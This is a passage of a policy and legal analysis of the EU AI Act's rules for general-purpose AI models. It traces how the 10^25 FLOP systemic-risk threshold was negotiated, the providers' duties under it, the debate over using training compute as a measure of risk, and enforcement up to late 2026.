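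In one way this was stricter than the October outline, because the Commission could examine the risks of the model itself. Under the outline, auditors would have checked only whether a provider had met its transparency duties. But those audits would have been regular, whereas a provider might never face a Commission evaluation. The annex also provided for fines as a share of worldwide turnover. Spain left the percentage blank and suggested delaying the fines until a year after the necessary implementing acts, which slightly resembled the sanction-free period in the joint paper.

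France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach when the ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

### The December deal and the vote in February

By the opening of the final trilogue on 6 December, the draft had moved back towards Parliament on several points. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of that date, lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and changed several duties:

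| Matter | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation with standard protocols | All GPAI models | Models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | No duty to test | Duty for models with systemic risk, with no requirement for outside testers |
| Energy use | No duty; Spain asked the ambassadors about adding it to the codes | Duty to record and report it for models with systemic risk |
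| Effect of following a code | Presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance until a European standard exists; only the standard gives the presumption |

The same draft exempted open-source models without systemic risk from most of the duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. This suited Mistral, which had released its first model under an open licence in September.

The negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December. Corporate Europe Observatory called it a major victory for the developers of the most advanced systems, because it dropped most of the binding duties that Parliament had wanted for all models. That is fair for the lower tier, but the three governments had initially asked for no tiers and no sanctions, and the deal included two tiers and fines. The companies were content. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later called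 the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

France was slower to accept the result. Two days after the deal, Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating technologies that it no longer produced. Germany announced its support at the end of January, but France kept its reservations until the last days. It wanted transparency duties that protected trade secrets and rules for high-risk systems that did not overburden companies. Mensch also objected to disclosing business secrets. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text, though France attached conditions about how the EU should apply it.

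Later that month Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The news was awkward for those who had defended lighter rules as a way to build an AI industry independent of the United States. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, people involved in the talks on the Act had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making much the same case as they had. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

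*Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". Mistral was probably negotiating with Microsoft, then, while still lobbying on the Act. But Mistral trained foundation models itself and had its own reasons to want lighter rules, so the overlap does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying.

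## The systemic-risk tier in law and its 10^25 threshold

Between 28 November and 6 December 2023, the negotiators lowered the training-compute threshold for the stricter tier by a factor of ten, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. They also removed a separate test that counted a model's business users.

| Text | Training compute | 10,000 business users | Instrument for changing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
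| Outline, 17 October | No figure | Possible test for systems used at scale | Implementing act |
| Presidency note, 28 November | 10^26 FLOP | Separate test for models | Implementing act |
| Draft, 6 December | 10^25 FLOP | No longer a test | Delegated act |
| Adopted Act | 10^25 FLOP | Criterion in Annex XIII | Delegated act |

### Who wanted the lower figure

No public document shows who asked for 10^25 or why. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December builds on an earlier Commission text but gives no reason for the change.

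After the deal, the Commission told journalists that the threshold was meant to cover the frontier models of the day, though negotiators had not considered whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini in particular, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, which covered the same briefing, said it was "completely unclear" whom the stricter rules were for.

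Judging by the drafts, the negotiators may also have lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP to make up for dropping the user test. In October, Spain had wanted to cover models beyond the state of the art, and 10^26 suited that aim because few if any existing models had reached it. By 28 November, the text defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4 met that definition, but the research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the November threshold. It would probably have entered the stricter tier through the user test. Without that test, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the tier almost empty.

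The higher figure may have come from President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued four weeks before the presidency's note. The order required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* pointed out that the EU's threshold was lower. Crossing it also had heavier consequences, because the American order mainly required developers to provide information, while the AI Act requires providers to test their models and reduce the risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

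The member states lost some control over the threshold in the same week. Spain had told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts, which give the member states a say, but warned them in the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November that it might have to give way to Parliament on some of these. The December draft instead provided for delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the Council can only block. When France and Germany later wanted a higher threshold, they had to persuade the Commission.

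### How a model enters the tier

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a GPAI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

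Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute test or learning that it will meet it. The November text did not include the requirement to notify in advance, which matters because developers reserve computing capacity ahead of time and so usually know the total before training ends. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects discussions with providers to start early in development.

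When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the tier. The provider can make this argument while accepting that its model is very capable, whereas under Spain's October outline it would have had to show that the model was not very capable.

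The user count ended up in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, along with parameters, training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, autonomy and access to tools. According to Kutterer, a draft of 7 December included 10,000 business users among such criteria. In the adopted annex, reaching that number creates a presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market, but only when the Commission is considering a designation. A provider therefore doesn't have to notify anyone merely because it has 10,000 business customers, although it would have had to under the November text. The annex also mentions registered end-users but sets no threshold for them, although *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives one of one million.

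Article 55 adds four duties to those of all GPAI providers. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
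- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The December draft made energy use a special duty of this tier, but it later became part of the documentation for all GPAI models. Providers in the tier have the same duties whether or not their models are open-source. The Commission advises open-source providers to deal with the risks before release, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

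These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then were given two more years to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A worked example

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The factor is six because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

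- **70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.
- **405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens:** 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

These are the sizes of two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller one would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Under the November figure of 10^26, neither would have met the compute test. Carey notes that the compute total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run, so a model that starts just below the threshold may cross it later.

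### What "systemic risk" covers

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

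The 28 November version of this definition mentioned national security, public policy and public health, but not fundamental rights, which first appeared in the 6 December draft. That draft required both reach and harmful effects, but the final law requires only one of them.

The addition of fundamental rights became important in March 2025, when a draft of the code of practice made it voluntary to assess risks to those rights and to democracy. Brando Benifei, six other negotiators from the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for Spain, protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. They argued that the drafters had confused the criteria for placing a model in the tier, which are its capabilities or reach, with the risks its provider must then assess, which are all those the definition lists. They urged Virkkunen to reject any code that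 did not reflect this distinction.

The drafting history supports the broader reading of "systemic risk", as does the Act's preamble, which gives discrimination and disinformation as examples. The best argument for the narrower reading is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a small model can discriminate too. The final code of practice of July 2025 stayed close to the narrower reading. It names four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers have more room to judge whether other risks are systemic.

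Carey thinks the problem is the term "systemic risk". In finance, where it originated, it means that one institution's failure brings down others connected to it. The AI Act uses the term for nearly any large harm a model may cause in society, and many of these harms are speculative and hard to measure. The definition of high-impact capabilities is also circular in practice, because it compares each model with the most advanced models at the time. Carey concludes that the law leaves much of the real decision to the companies that create the risks, through the code of practice and their own assessments.

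That conclusion is a little too strong. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and close to a thousand participants took part, including academics, civil society groups and representatives of the member states. But the complaint about vagueness has held up. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the code, is a legal analysis of a single commitment, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Its questions still include how providers should interpret that commitment and what they should do first.

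### The dispute over compute

Industry groups had objected during the talks that compute does not measure risk. The European AI Forum, with Aleph Alpha, wrote that a FLOP count shows only that a model may be large, and that a fixed threshold would need constant updating and be easy to get around. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023) claimed that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact".

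Google made the most careful version of the argument. It accepted that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but only if their design, training method and data stay the same. It also compared two hypothetical models trained with equal compute. The first developer checks the data carefully and keeps testing the model for safety, while the second does neither, so the second model is more dangerous. Google therefore wanted to classify models by their performance in tests, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how the manufacturer built them.

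Google was right that compute is a poor measure of risk, but its alternative depended on tests that Google said were still at an early stage. A regulator would also first have to decide which models to test. It can use compute to do that, and a developer can't lower a model's compute figure by having the model do badly on a test.

Others accepted compute as the measure but disputed the threshold. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) argued that 10^25 was too high, since by his count only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. To show that compliance would be affordable, he cited a study in which the think tank The Future Society put compliance costs for models of that size at roughly 1% of their development costs.

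Stanford CRFM preferred to measure a model's effect on society. Its possible measures included the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, users of those applications, and queries. For open models, which people can run without telling the developer, it suggested that anyone building a product declare which model it uses. These measures are closer to what the law is meant to control but, like Spain's count of high-risk applications, they come too late to trigger testing before release. Stanford CRFM allowed for other measures if nobody could track impact well enough by the time the law applied.

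The Act answers these objections in part. A provider whose model is large but harmless can use the rebuttal, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, using criteria that include several of Stanford's. It can also change the threshold. Compute then serves as a first filter, which is much easier to defend than using it as a measure of risk. But this works only if the Commission corrects the filter's mistakes, which takes staff and a willingness to overrule companies. Carey's example of a mistake, a smaller model that becomes dangerous once someone builds it into critical infrastructure, is less convincing because the Act's high-risk rules are meant to cover that use.

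### How the threshold has aged

The number of models above the threshold has grown from the handful that Hacker counted in December 2023 to about 25 in 2025, according to Carey, who also gives a figure of 63 models at the 10^24 level in December 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of further models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. With dozens of models above it, the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models, as the Commission's FAQ had said it should.

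Capable models can stay below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same estimate, with the parameters in use, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about a third of the threshold, yet the model competed with some of the best of its day. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds two other techniques that weaken the compute test: distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

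A further difficulty is that Article 51 counts only training compute, while a model can also give better answers by spending longer on each question. Carey expects developers to shift effort toward compute at the time of use, which would make models more capable without moving them closer to the threshold.

Raising the threshold would release models that are no longer exceptional, while lowering it would catch efficient models. No single number can solve both problems, so the Commission would have to combine a higher threshold with designations or other tests, which it has the power to do. Under Article 51, it "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a duty, although the words "when necessary" leave the timing largely to the Commission.

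So far the European Commission has preferred to explain the rules. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that it published guidelines for providers on 18 July 2025, partly to answer companies' complaints about the burden of the Act. Under an earlier draft, according to Pinsent Masons, a company that used more than a third of the threshold compute to modify someone else's model would count as the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office knew of no modification that large.

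Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September. By February 2026 it had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year but had postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is hard to defend, since the Commission would need the criteria to designate efficient models below the threshold. In April it had still not committed to a new number. It does not appear to have adopted one since, or to have designated any model below 10^25.

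The 2026 revision of the AI Act (the Digital Omnibus on AI) seems not to have changed the tier. None of the main changes listed in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) concerns it; the most important was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The omnibus did relate to another of Carey's criticisms, that the law places heavy duties on models but few on the general-purpose systems through which they reach people. Slaughter and May's *EU agree simplification of AI rules* reports that the AI Office will now oversee certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This puts one regulator in charge of both but adds no new duties for the systems.

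### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as well as impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator" as a result. That may be right about its formal powers, but the Commission does not seem to have fined a model provider yet.

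Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules that would give a provider at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission could keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation if there was a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggested a breach.

Providers still lack a European standard that would give them a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one for GPAI models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026). The Commission points providers to the code of practice instead.
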